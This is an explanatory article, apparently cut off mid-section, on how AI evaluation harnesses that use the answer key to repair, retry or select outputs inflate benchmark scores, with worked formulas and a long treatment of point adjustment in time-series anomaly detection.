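# Ground-truth-aware repair in AI evaluation: how it inflates scores and how to rule it out

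## What it means to repair an output with the answer key

In an AI evaluation, evaluators give a system questions or tasks whose correct answers they already have, then measure how much of its output matches that answer key. Software usually processes the output before it is scored. It may extract a short answer from a long reply, close a missing bracket, ask again after a failure, or pick one output from several. Much of this is harmless, and some of it is necessary. But if the software uses the answer key in these steps, the score includes help that the system couldn't get in real use.

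"Ground-truth-aware repair" is a descriptive phrase for this practice, not a settled term. Researchers in anomaly detection (finding unusual stretches in streams of data) call one form of it "adjustment". Those who study whether language models can correct their own mistakes use the term "oracle feedback". Papers on classifiers report results at the "best threshold", which often means the cut-off that scored best against the test answers. Someone who knows one of these names may well not realize that the others describe the same thing. All of them are forms of leakage, an older and much broader term. *Leakage in data mining* (2012) defines it as introducing information about the prediction target "that should not be legitimately available to mine from".

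### One item from prompt to score

The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect*, an open-source framework for testing language models, comes with a small example dataset in which every row has an input and a target. In one row, a sweater starts in a bucket and Hannah moves it to the pantry. The question is where Hannah will look for the sweater, and the target is "pantry".

That target is the label, the answer an evaluation treats as correct for one test item. It is also called the ground truth, gold answer or reference answer. A label may not be correct, because it depends on choices made by the people who created it. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, give the example of a much-used mushroom dataset whose compiler put every species of unknown edibility in the poisonous class. Later users have taken "poisonous" as fact and cannot tell which mushrooms were doubtful.

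To run the sweater item, somebody needs a harness, the software that sends test items to a system, collects the outputs and passes them on for scoring. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Evaluation Engineering*, studied 57 such programs and separate them from benchmarks: a benchmark fixes what an evaluation tests, a harness how. Here the harness turns the row into a prompt. Suppose the prompt asks for the answer in JSON, a text format for structured data, with a single field called "location". The model writes two sentences of reasoning and then this:

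`{"location": "bucket"`

The whole reply, including the reasoning, is the raw output. The harness tries to extract an answer from it by dropping the reasoning, keeping everything from the opening bracket onwards, and passing that fragment to a JSON parser. The parser rejects it because the closing bracket is missing. An output from which the harness cannot extract an answer is unparseable. The harness can leave the fragment as it is or repair it. Repair here means any change to a system's output, or any choice among its outputs, between generation and scoring. The scorer, a program or a person, then compares the final output with "pantry" and records a 1 or a 0. The harness averages these over all items to get the score.

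That average depends on how failures are counted. Under the UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Policy* for Inspect, an answer in the wrong format counts as incorrect, but an item is left out of the average if the grading itself fails. If four items produce one right answer, one wrong answer, one crash during scoring and one unreadable verdict from a grading model, the accuracy is therefore 1/2, not 1/4.

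*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) writes evaluation as a chain of nested functions: dataset, prompt, inference, extraction and scoring, and aggregation. It therefore treats a score as a property of the whole chain, not of the model alone. One benchmark in the audit cut off generation at the first line break. Qwen3.6 produced a line break in its reasoning before giving an answer, so it returned nothing. Letting it finish and then removing the reasoning recovered 85.9 percentage points. A blanket ban on processing outputs would be a bad rule because it would forbid this correction, which needs no labels.

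### Two repairs of one malformed answer

In what follows, x is the input, o is the system's output and y is the label. A label-blind repair is a function r(x, o) that uses only information the system would also have when deployed. A label-aware repair is a function r(x, o, y) whose result also depends on the label.

A harness can repair the broken sweater answer in two ways. It can add the missing bracket, which gives a well-formed answer, "bucket", that the scorer marks wrong. Or it can look up what the field should contain and fill in "pantry", which the scorer marks right. In both cases, the harness might log the step as "fixed malformed JSON".

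One can tell them apart by changing only the label y in the dataset, for example to "bathtub", and checking whether the repaired output changes.

| Repair | Result when the label is "pantry" | Result when the label is "bathtub" |
|---|---|---|
| Close the bracket | `{"location": "bucket"}` | `{"location": "bucket"}` |
| Fill in the label's value | `{"location": "pantry"}` | `{"location": "bathtub"}` |

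Closing the bracket gives the same result in both columns, so that repair is label-blind. Filling in the value copies whatever answer the dataset contains, so it would have produced "pantry" even if the model had replied "attic" or left the field empty.

The test has to cover every label the item could have. For example, a harness for arithmetic questions might replace the model's answer with the label whenever the two differ by one, on the assumption that the model made a slip. If the model answers 5, changing the label from 9 to 10 leaves the repaired answer at 5, so the repair appears not to use the label. But with a label of 4, the repaired answer becomes 4. A repair is label-aware if any two labels produce different repaired answers, and a single match is little evidence that it isn't. If the repair involves chance, such as drawing a fresh sample from a model, the test also has to hold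 the random seed fixed.

Use of the answer key is less obvious when the repair only chooses between candidate answers. A harness might have two extraction rules, one that reads the first place name in a reply and one that reads the last, and keep whichever result matches the label. Neither rule uses y, and every word in the final answer came from the model. But if the reply mentions both the bucket and the pantry, changing the label from one to the other changes which word the harness keeps. The choice depends on y, so the repair is r(x, o, y).

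A repair can also look like r(x, o) but still have access to the answer because x contains it, so changing y has to mean changing every copy of y, including any in x. In *Leakage-Resistant Evaluation of AI-Generated Database Specifications in Specification-Driven Migration*, Grynets, Fedorchuk and Lyashkevych (2026) found that the identifiers of their test records had encoded the labels, because a defective record's identifier contained the exact category of its defect. They replaced the identifiers, and they run an automated test that rewrites all the labels and checks that the models' inputs and outputs stay byte-for-byte identical.

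Evaluation software usually keeps the label where other code can read it. Inspect, for example, passes a single object from step to step while it works on an item. The UK AI Security Institute's *inspect_ai.solver* lists the scoring target among that object's attributes, next to the input and the model's output, so code that runs before scoring can read the target in one line. Whether a repair is label-blind therefore depends on what the programmer wrote, and an outsider cannot assume that it is.

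### Why the label has to wait for the scorer

People expect a system that answers 80% of test items correctly to do about that well on similar questions that nobody has answered yet. Those questions have no y. A repair of the form r(x, o) can still run on them, but r(x, o, y) cannot, so a score that relied on r(x, o, y) predicts the performance of a system that nobody can deploy.

In symbols, let s be the scorer's verdict, 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and let n be the number of items. A label-blind evaluation computes

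score = (1/n) Σ s( r(xᵢ, oᵢ), yᵢ )

and a label-aware one computes

score = (1/n) Σ s( r(xᵢ, oᵢ, yᵢ), yᵢ ).

The label y belongs in the outer position because the scorer needs something to compare the output with, and a score that stayed the same under every possible set of labels would be worthless. The rule concerns the inner position, which covers everything that happens before the scorer starts. The inflation is the difference between the two scores. In the limiting case, where the repair returns y, even a system that outputs blank pages gets full marks.

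*Zugwise* (Trippen, 2026) describes software that reconstructs chess games from handwritten scoresheets and stops to ask a human operator when a move looks misread. Trippen tests it by replaying games whose correct moves are known. At each stop, the test harness selects the correct move from the program's list of candidates, or inserts it if it is missing, so that the replay can continue. The harness acts as an oracle, a component with access to the label. The replay stopped 87 times over eight games. At 76 of those stops, the right action was to repair a misread move, and the program's top suggestion was correct at 63 of the 76.

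The 83% measures how well the program ranks its suggestions, not the share of errors it solves. Trippen declines to publish any "percent solved" number because "such a figure would describe the oracle's performance". After every stop, the oracle restores the correct position, whereas in real use a wrong move would leave the program reading all the later moves against a wrong position. Oracle scores have legitimate uses like this one, often as upper bounds, as long as nobody presents them as the system's own performance.

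An oracle is not equivalent to the person who works beside this program in real use, because that person has only a smudged scoresheet to read and can misread it. Trippen compared operator-checked records of 45 games with an expert's independent transcription and settled every disagreement by going back to the original sheets. The two records differed on 13 moves. The operator-checked version was wrong on seven of them and the expert on six, though Trippen was both operator and judge, so the exact split deserves some caution. If someone had used the expert's record as the key and corrected the program's output to match, six correct readings would have become wrong, and the measured accuracy would have gone up.

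A second objection is that deployed systems do get feedback. Compilers reject bad code, and databases reject malformed queries. That feedback is also fair to use in a test, because it does not come from the label. *ContractRL* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) repairs broken tool calls, the structured requests through which a language model operates other software. The repair model receives the broken call, along with an error code and a pointer to the faulty field from a validator that checks the call against the tool's public rules. It gets at most two attempts. The harness loads the correct call for scoring only after it has frozen the record of edits.

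In one of their tests, on 64 held-out cases, a small model given the validator's report produced calls that passed validation about 97% of the time and matched the correct call about 91% of the time. Without the report, both figures were below 9%. So repair can work well without access to the label. The six-point gap between 97% and 91% consists of calls that are well formed but wrong, like "bucket" with its bracket closed. A repair with access to the label could have closed that gap and raised the published figure.

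It also matters which software does the repairing. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, distinguishes the evaluation harness, which runs and grades the test, from the agent harness, the code around a model that lets it use tools and act over many steps. The score should include the effect of a retry loop in the agent harness, because that loop ships with the product, but not the effect of one in the evaluation harness, which is used only during testing. Published results often don't separate the two. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) lists parsing, retrying and stopping among the decisions that affect a score. It cites independent monitoring in which changing only the surrounding code moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. Such a difference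 is legitimate if the code is always deployed with the model and never reads the label.

Repair with the answer key can especially inflate claims about reliability, which is how dependably a system gives correct results, including across repeated runs of the same task. In Anthropic's worked example, an agent that succeeds in 75% of its attempts has about a 42% chance of succeeding three times out of three. If the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in three is about 98%. An evaluator with the key can pick out a successful attempt whenever there is one, and so report the 98% figure. A customer without the key has to take whichever answer the agent gives, which will be wrong about a quarter of the time.

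### Training on test items is a different problem

Answers can also leak through benchmark contamination, which Zhao and colleagues describe as an overlap between training data and evaluation data. A model trained on the test items may reproduce their answers from memory.

Contamination changes the model, whereas label-aware repair changes how its outputs are treated. The change-the-label question distinguishes the two. A model that has memorised the sweater item replies "pantry" whatever label the dataset now gives, so editing the label changes nothing before scoring. Passing that test is therefore no evidence that the training data were clean, and a model with clean training data can still get an inflated score from a harness that fills in its answers.

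Memorisation and repair also need different remedies. Newly written test items deal with memorisation, since the model cannot have seen them, but they don't stop a harness from copying from the key, because the new items come with a new key. Repair is much easier to undo. If the harness stored the raw outputs, including first attempts, an auditor can rerun the later steps without the labels and measure the inflation exactly. Berriche and colleagues call this kind of check re-scoring. It holds the model's outputs fixed and changes only what happens to them afterwards, so it cannot remove memorised answers from the model.

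## Why label-aware repair raises the score

An auditor can estimate the inflation from three rates, even without the raw outputs. Let a be the system's accuracy before any repair, r the share of wrong answers that a repair turns right, and d the share of right answers that it turns wrong. Here r is a number, not the repair function r(x, o). The repair can be anything that produces a second answer, such as a rule, a fresh sample, or a request that the model check its work.

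### What one round of repair adds

Suppose the harness revises every answer. Right answers make up a share a of the items, and a fraction d of them go bad. Wrong answers make up the other 1 − a, and a fraction r of them come good. So

score after revising everything = a + (1 − a)r − ad.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) derive the same identity in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, using the share of right answers that a model keeps, 1 − d, and the share of wrong answers that it fixes, r.

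Now suppose the harness compares each answer with the label first and revises only the wrong ones. It never touches a right answer, so nothing can break and the last term disappears:

score after revising only wrong answers = a + (1 − a)r.

Neither 1 − a nor r can be negative, so this kind of repair cannot lower the score. The score stays the same if the repair fixes nothing (r = 0) and rises to 100% if the repair copies in the label (r = 1).

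On a test of 1,000 items with a = 0.70, r = 0.30 and d = 0.10, the system starts with 700 right answers and 300 wrong ones. Revising every answer fixes 90 and breaks 70, which leaves 720 right, a score of 0.72. Revising only the wrong answers fixes the same 90 and breaks none, which gives 0.79. The seven extra points come from the 70 right answers that the system would have broken in real use.

The inflation is ad, or 7 points here, if the system would revise everything without the label, and (1 − a)r, or 9 points, if it would revise nothing. Reporting the 9 points as the benefit of self-correction overstates it a good deal, because the label-blind benefit is 2 points.

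The label can even make a harmful repair look helpful. Revising every answer raises accuracy only while a is below r/(r + d), which is 75% with these rates. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) derives this break-even point for agents that repeatedly check and rewrite a plan. A system that starts at 90% would drop to 84% by revising everything, but its label-aware score would rise to 93%. Wu and colleagues measured d close to 0.94 in some repair runs. With d that high, the system in the example would fall from 70% to about 13%, but its label-aware score would still rise to 79%.

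### The label as a perfect trigger

Many real systems revise only some of their answers, for instance those in which the model has little confidence. Let h be the share of wrong answers that trigger a revision (the true-positive rate) and f the share of right answers that do (the false-positive rate). Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, give the general form, which in these symbols is

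score = a + (1 − a)hr − afd.

With a, r and d as before, different triggers give these scores:

| Which answers the harness revises | h | f | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.700 |
| Half of them, at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.710 |
| All of them | 1 | 1 | 0.720 |
| Those that a fairly good label-blind check flags | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.758 |
| Only the wrong ones, using the label | 1 | 0 | 0.790 |

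The score rises with h and falls with f, and both lie between 0 and 1, so the best possible trigger has h = 1 and f = 0. An oracle gets these values without any skill at spotting errors, because it runs the scorer's comparison early.

The same conclusion follows from looking at items one at a time, without averages. Each item has an original answer and a revised one, and the trigger determines which is kept. A label-blind trigger sometimes keeps a wrong answer when the other is right. The oracle keeps a right answer whenever there is one, so its score is the share of items with at least one right answer. No label-blind trigger can score higher on the same pairs of answers.

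The oracle scores higher than a label-blind trigger for two reasons. It repairs some of the errors that the trigger misses, which adds (1 − a)(1 − h)r, and it avoids the damage done when the trigger needlessly sends right answers for revision, which adds afd. For the fairly good check in the table, these gains are 1.8 and 1.4 points, or 3.2 in total.

A decent confidence signal may achieve only a small part of the gain that the label makes possible. In one of Chen and colleagues' synthetic cases, 74% of the initial answers are right (a = 0.74), and revision fixes 28% of the wrong answers it touches (r = 0.28) but spoils 96% of the right ones (d = 0.96). The signal ranks a right answer above a wrong one 80% of the time. Even at the best cut-off, revising the low-confidence answers adds only about 0.3 points, while using the label to revise only the wrong answers would add 7.3. Right answers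 are in the majority and revision usually spoils them, so revising raises the score only if the share of wrong answers the trigger selects (h) is almost ten times the share of right answers it selects (f).

### Retrying until the answer is right

A harness with the label doesn't have to stop after one round. It can keep every right answer and send the wrong ones back again. Let c be the chance of fixing a wrong answer in each round. The share of wrong answers starts at 1 − a, and every round multiplies it by 1 − c. After t rounds,

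score = 1 − (1 − c)^t (1 − a).

With a = 0.6 and c = 0.3, the share of wrong answers falls from 0.40 to 0.28, then 0.196, then about 0.137, so three retries raise the score from 60% to about 86%. Each retry multiplies the share of wrong answers by 1 − c, so for any c above zero the score tends to 100%, though a smaller c means it takes more retries. A program that guesses at random on four-option questions, and guesses again at random from all four each time the harness rejects its answer, has a = c = 0.25 and scores about 96% after ten retries.

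Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derive this formula as a special case in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*. In their general model, the system revises every answer in every round, and accuracy moves towards c/(c + d) wherever it starts. With c = 0.3 and d = 0.1, that limit is 75%. A system that starts at 60% reaches about 72% after three label-blind rounds, compared with 86% when the label decides which answers to keep. A system that starts at 95% becomes less accurate with every label-blind round.

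Deployed systems often replace the label with a verifier, a component that accepts or rejects answers on other grounds, such as a second model or a set of software tests. A verifier that makes mistakes also imposes a ceiling. Suppose a harness draws fresh answers until the verifier accepts one. If p is the chance that a fresh answer is right, and the verifier accepts a share T of right answers and F of wrong ones, then accuracy cannot exceed

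pT / (pT + (1 − p)F).

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) works through a case with p = 0.4, T = 0.9 and F = 0.47, where the ceiling is about 56% however many answers the harness draws. Asking the verifier many times and taking the majority verdict lowers the ceiling to 50% in this case, because the verifier accepts 60% of the wrong answers on most calls, which raises F to 0.6. The ceiling is 100% only if the verifier never accepts a wrong answer (F = 0), which is true by construction when the verifier checks against the label.

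Repeated use can also make a verifier less reliable, which doesn't happen with a label. According to *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (2026), a verifier that is reliable on single queries can still let wrong answers accumulate in a loop, because the generator adapts to earlier verdicts and can find the verifier's weaknesses. So a curve of accuracy against retries measured with labels is a poor predictor of the same loop's accuracy with a verifier.

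### Five runs that must all succeed

One measure of reliability is pass^k, which *Beyond pass@1* (2026) defines as the chance that all k independent runs of a task succeed. If each run succeeds with probability p, that chance is p^k.

Under label-blind conditions, the system in the first example has a 0.72^5, or about 0.19, chance of five successes in a row. With label-aware repair inside each run, that chance appears to be 0.79^5, or about 0.31. A 7-point inflation in the single-run score becomes an inflation of more than 11 points, and the system looks almost 60% more likely to succeed in all five runs. Retries increase the distortion. After three rounds per run, the system that starts at 60% has about a 19% chance of five successes if the retries are label-blind, but 48% if the harness uses the label to decide what to retry.

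These figures treat every task as equally hard. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) point out in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that one should raise each task's own success rate to the power k and then average the results, which generally gives a different number from raising the overall average to the power k. Suppose the system always succeeds on 72% of tasks and always fails on the rest. Then it gets five successes in a row on 72% of tasks, not 19%. If label-aware repair raises the share of always-solved tasks to 79%, the inflation is still only 7 points.

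Real agents can be far from the equal-difficulty case. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models 20 times each on 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of single attempts. If every task were equally hard, it would have about a 0.03% chance of passing any given task all 20 times, and the expected number of such tasks in the whole set would be less than one. It passed 241 tasks all 20 times. The 0.19 and 0.31 are therefore best read as illustrating how repetition can magnify an inflated score. To measure the actual effect on a benchmark, an evaluator needs each task's success rate with and without the label.

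### Why the inflation doesn't cancel in comparisons

Label-aware repair can raise some systems' scores more than others, so it can change their order on a leaderboard. The bonus, (1 − a)r, depends on how many errors a system makes and how easily those errors can be repaired.

If repair fixes the same share r of two systems' failures, it multiplies the gap between their scores by 1 − r. With r = 0.3, scores of 80% and 60% become 86% and 72%, so a 20-point lead shrinks to 14. After three rounds at the same rate, the lead is under 7 points. The better system stays ahead, but a real difference can become smaller than the measurement noise. Milletarì and Kundu compared the Qwen3.8-27B model with a version further trained on business tasks. Li and colleagues report single-attempt scores of 51.7% for the original and 60.8% for the further-trained version. When one success in five attempts was enough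 to pass a task, the difference was no longer statistically significant, and with 20 attempts the two were almost indistinguishable. An evaluator who used labels to pick out the successful attempt would have concluded that the training had almost no effect.

Ranks can reverse if the weaker system's errors are easier to fix. Consider two invented systems, P and Q:

| | System P | System Q |
|---|---|---|
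| Accuracy of first answers (a) | 80% | 70% |
| Wrong answers that revision fixes (r) | 20% | 60% |
| Right answers that revision breaks (d) | 5% | 20% |
| Score after revising everything | 80% | 74% |
| Score after revising only wrong answers | 84% | 88% |

P scores higher than Q before revision and after label-blind revision, but Q scores higher with label-aware repair. Revision fixes answers worth 18 points for Q and breaks answers worth 14, and the label-aware score counts only the fixes. For P, the fixed and broken answers are worth 4 points each, so ignoring the broken ones inflates its score much less. In general, label-aware repair puts the weaker system ahead whenever its remaining errors, (1 − a)(1 − r), are fewer than the other system's.

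Measured rates can produce the same reversal. On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, Yang and colleagues (2024) report that Llama3-8B scored 78.1% and the much larger Deepseek-67B scored 82.3% after both models had revised all their answers. Llama fixed 44.9% of its errors and Deepseek fixed 3.7%. Using those fix rates as r in a + (1 − a)r gives about 84.0% for Llama and 83.1% for Deepseek. The models are old and the new lead is under a point, but the change in order comes entirely from using the label to choose which answers to revise.

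The effect is larger among current models if the harness picks from many attempts. In Li and colleagues' results, Claude Opus 5 beats Kimi-K3 by 66.5% to 57.4% on single attempts, but Kimi-K3 leads by 93.9% to 79.1% when a task counts as passed if any of 20 attempts succeeded. They present the second pair of scores as a measure of what a model can discover through retries, which is a fair use of an oracle score. Those scores would put the models in the wrong order if they were used to rank how well each would serve a customer.

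Label-aware repair also raises small models' scores. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports the effect of using an oracle to tell two Llama models which of their answers to a set of competition maths problems were wrong. The 8B model's score rose from 7.5% to 52.5%, overtaking the 3B model's, which rose from 15.0% to 37.5%.

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) suggests that weaker systems' errors are generally easier to fix because weaker models make arithmetic mistakes while stronger ones misread the problem. On a 500-problem test, up to three rounds of retrying fixed 114 of GPT-3.5's 168 errors but only 6 of DeepSeek's 30. Adding those fixes to the original scores would cut DeepSeek's lead from 27.6 percentage points to 6. But 30 errors is a very small sample, and the models classified their own errors.

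The 2024 rates from Yang and colleagues don't show a consistent pattern either. Llama3-70B started at 90.7% on GSM8K and fixed 48.1% of its errors, while Deepseek-7B started at 61.2% and fixed 5.6%. Label-aware repair would have widened the gap from 29.5 points to nearly 32. It seems safer to say that weaker systems have more room to gain, and that nobody can tell how much they gained from the label-aware scores alone.

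Without an oracle, a weak system usually can't catch up with a stronger one through repeated sampling. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) reports that weaker models cannot reach top-level performance this way if the verifier lets false positives through. They solve the easy tasks within a few attempts, and the verifier is more likely to accept a wrong answer on the hard tasks that remain.

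### When the rates are not constant

A harness that replaces only wrong answers cannot lower the score on any item, so it cannot lower the total. This holds whatever the rates are, but the size of the effect depends on them.

The retry formula assumes that every wrong answer has the same chance c of being fixed in each round. Suppose instead that half the wrong answers have a 60% chance and the other half have none. The average is still 30%, but three retries raise a system's score from 60% to about 79%, not 86%, and no number of retries raises it above 80%. The score approaches 100% only if every item has some chance of success. When items differ in difficulty, using the average c overstates the gain from retrying, because the easy errors are fixed first.

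How much this matters seems to depend on the number of retries. Yang and colleagues found in their 2025 experiments that the constant-rate curve fitted Llama3-8B well over five rounds, including when an oracle stopped the model from revising correct answers. The curve fits badly over 20 attempts at business tasks. A constant 66.5% success rate implies that Claude Opus 5 would pass practically every task at least once, yet it never passed 106 of the 507. Milletarì and Kundu note that observing no successes does not prove that the true probability is zero, so some of those 106 tasks may have a small chance of success.

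The comparison between 0.72 and 0.79 also assumes that r is the same with and without the label, which may well be false. On a four-option question, telling a model "your answer is wrong" rules out one option, and that alone raises the chance of a lucky guess from 1/4 to 1/3. If the label lifts the fix rate from r to r′, the inflation over revising everything grows from ad to ad + (1 − a)(r′ − r). With r′ = 0.5 in the first example, the label-aware score would be 0.85 and the inflation 13 points.

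The values of r and d are only as reliable as the method used to measure them. An unparseable first answer counts as wrong, so a second attempt that only corrects the format counts as a fix. Chen and colleagues found that such format effects outweighed real changes of answer in the test settings where unparseable answers were common. The formulas also don't cover an evaluator who runs the whole test several times and keeps the highest score, which adds a gain from luck even if no individual answer changes.

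## Overwriting predictions: point adjustment in anomaly detection

Researchers in anomaly detection have openly used label-aware repair for years as a standard step in scoring. A detector assigns an anomaly score to each moment in a stream of measurements, such as the number of orders on a website each minute, and flags the moments that score above a threshold. The labels mark which moments were really anomalous. These usually form unbroken segments because faults tend to last for a while.

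In point adjustment, the evaluator looks up the labelled segments before scoring. If the detector flagged even one moment in a segment, the evaluator changes its output so that it flags the whole segment. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection via Variational Auto-Encoder for Seasonal KPIs in Web Applications*, introduced the method. It "adjusts the predictions using the ground truth", as Sarfraz, Chen and colleagues (2024) put it in *Quo Vadis, Unsupervised Time Series Anomaly Detection?*

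### From one flag to a whole segment

Accuracy is a poor measure here because anomalies are rare. If 5% of moments are anomalous, a detector that never flags anything is right 95% of the time. Researchers therefore count true positives (TP, anomalous moments that the detector flagged), false positives (FP, normal moments that it flagged) and false negatives (FN, anomalous moments that it missed), and compute

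precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Precision is the share of flags that are right, and recall is the share of anomalous moments that the detector flagged. F1 is high only if both are high.

Point adjustment works as follows:

1. Apply the threshold, which gives a 1 (flagged) or a 0 for every moment.
2. Find each unbroken segment that the labels mark as anomalous.
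3. If the detector's output contains at least one 1 in that segment, set the whole segment to 1.
4. Leave everything else alone, including false alarms and segments that the detector missed completely.
5. Compute precision, recall and F1 from the new output.

Xu and colleagues illustrate this with ten minutes of data:

| Minute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
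| Label | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Detector's output | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adjusted output | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The detector missed minute 3 but flagged minutes 4 and 5, so the adjustment marks minute 3 as flagged too. The second segment is still missed. Precision rises from 0.5 to 0.6, recall from 0.33 to 0.5, and F1 from 0.40 to about 0.55.

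This repair is label-aware because changing the labels changes the repaired predictions. If the labels marked minutes 6 to 8 as the anomaly instead, the repair would turn the same detector output into flags at minutes 1, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8.

The adjustment can turn misses into hits, but it never adds a false positive or removes a hit. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* that precision, recall and F1 can therefore only go up. Revising only the wrong answers has the same one-sided effect.

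*Unsupervised anomaly detection in time-series* (Mejri, Lopez-Fuentes and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which point adjustment raises F1 from 0.32 to 0.85. Precision rises from 0.75 to 0.92 and recall from 0.2 to 0.79. For every 100 anomalous moments, the detector had flagged 20, along with about 7 normal ones. The evaluator then uses the labels to add 59 more correct detections, for a total of 79, while the number of false positives stays the same.

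### Why random flags score well

Suppose a detector ignores the data and flags each moment at random with probability p. It misses a segment of L moments only if it fails to flag every one of them, which has probability (1 − p)^L. So the chance that it hits the segment is

1 − (1 − p)^L.

If all segments have the same length, this is also the expected recall after point adjustment, since one hit earns the whole segment. Let g be the share of moments that are anomalous, and R the adjusted recall. Then, in the long run,

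adjusted precision = gR / (gR + (1 − g)p).

Gim and Min (2023), in *Evaluation Strategy of Time-series Anomaly Detection with Decay function*, derive both formulas in slightly different notation.

Suppose a series has 100,000 moments, of which 5% are anomalous, in 50 segments of 100 moments each. A detector that flags 2% of moments at random flags about 100 anomalous ones and 1,900 normal ones. Its precision is 0.05 and its recall 0.02, so its F1 is about 0.03. But its chance of flagging at least one moment in any given segment is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 0.87. It does so in about 43 of the 50 segments, and the adjustment raises its true positives from about 100 to more than 4,300. The 1,900 false positives don't change. Precision is now about 0.70 and recall 0.87, so F1 is about 0.77.

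Longer segments make this easier, because a random detector needs fewer flags to hit them and so raises fewer false alarms. The following table keeps 5% of moments anomalous and uses a flagging rate close to the best one for each length:

| Segment length | Share of moments flagged | Chance of hitting a segment | F1 before adjustment | F1 after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.37 |
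| 100 | 2% | 0.87 | 0.03 | 0.77 |
| 1,000 | 0.4% | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.95 |

According to Kim and colleagues, segments in the common benchmarks generally last between 100 and 5,000 moments.

Random detectors find it harder to score well under point adjustment when anomalies are rarer. Xu and colleagues developed the method on data from a large internet company, and in one of their three datasets only 0.41% of moments were anomalous. With segments of 100 moments, a random detector could not score above about 0.32 on that dataset. Point adjustment may therefore have inflated scores much less in its original setting than on the later benchmarks, where anomalies are far more common.

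### Random scores on five benchmarks

Kim and colleagues tested this on five widely used benchmarks. SWaT and WADI come from small-scale water treatment and distribution systems that researchers attacked. SMD comes from 28 servers, and MSL and SMAP come from NASA spacecraft. They compared seven published detectors with random anomaly scores, averaged over five runs, and with an untrained neural network. Every method, including the random one, used the threshold that gave it the best score on the test labels.

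| Benchmark | Best published detector, adjusted F1 | Random scores, adjusted F1 | Random scores, plain F1 | Untrained network, plain F1 | Best published detector, plain F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | 0.935 | 0.969 | 0.216 | 0.789 | 0.810 |
| WADI | 0.855 | 0.965 | 0.109 | 0.331 | 0.570 |
| MSL | 0.927 | 0.931 | 0.190 | 0.236 | 0.217 |
| SMAP | 0.942 | 0.961 | 0.227 | 0.229 | 0.333 |
| SMD | 0.944 | 0.804 | 0.080 | 0.466 | 0.529 |

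With point adjustment, random scores beat all seven detectors on four of the five benchmarks. The exception, SMD, has relatively few anomalies, and its anomalous segments last only 90 time steps on average.

The random scores' plain F1 values are above zero, but they are not evidence of skill. A detector that flags every moment has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share of anomalous moments. On WADI, where that share is 5.77%, this gives an F1 of 0.109, the same as the random scores.

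The untrained network is a more demanding comparison. Its output is close to zero whatever it receives, so the anomaly score, which is the gap between input and output, is just the size of the input. Many anomalies in these benchmarks are spikes, which are large inputs, so the untrained network comes close to the best trained detector on SWaT and beats all of them on MSL. Only one of the seven, a graph-based model called GDN, did better than the untrained network on four of the five benchmarks, and also better than using the raw size of the input as the score. Removing point adjustment therefore also shows that much of the apparent progress was small.

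Point adjustment also changes which detectors look best. Kim and colleagues compared adjusted and plain F1 across several methods on SWaT and found a rank correlation of 0.07, so the two orderings were almost unrelated. On WADI the correlation was 0.43. Gim and Min tested the Anomaly Transformer, a published detector, on MSL, SMAP and SWaT. On all three, its plain F1 matched that of random scores to three decimal places, yet it had the highest adjusted F1, between 0.88 and 0.94.

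The size of the effect depends on the threshold. In Gim and Min's tests, random scores reached an adjusted F1 of 0.907 on MSL but only 0.453 on SWaT, less than half the SWaT score that Kim and colleagues found. A random detector would score about 0.45 on SWaT if it flagged a third of all moments. It would hit nearly every anomalous segment but also raise a very large number of false alarms. A modest adjusted score for one random detector is therefore weak evidence that a benchmark is safe from this inflation, because the same detector may score much higher at another threshold.

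### Requiring more than one flag

Kim and colleagues propose a stricter version, PA%K, which fills in a segment only if the detector flagged more than K% of it. At K = 0 this is ordinary point adjustment, and at K = 100 it is plain F1. In the example with 100-moment segments, a detector that flags 2% of moments at random expects two flags per segment, so at K = 20 it would almost never get a segment filled in. If it flagged enough moments to pass the threshold, false alarms would make its precision very low.

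To avoid choosing K, one can compute F1 for every K from 0 to 100 and take the area under the curve. On SWaT, the area was 0.88 for a trained network and 0.41 for random scores. Kim and colleagues recommend PA%K as an addition to existing metrics, not a replacement. Some researchers now use it roughly that way; *Detecting the Undetectable* (2026), for example, reports plain F1, point-adjusted F1 and the area under the PA%K curve.

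PA%K still copies labels into the output, though less often, and it can give a useful detector a low score. Gim and Min constructed a case in which one detector raises an alarm as soon as the incident starts and then stays quiet. With K at 20, its F1 is 0.222. Another detector detects the same incident much later but flags more of it, and its F1 is 0.933. An operator would surely prefer the first detector. Gim and Min's variant still fills in labels but reduces the credit with each moment of delay. With a mild reduction, the early detector scores 0.933 and the late one 0.729.

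### An operator needs only one alarm

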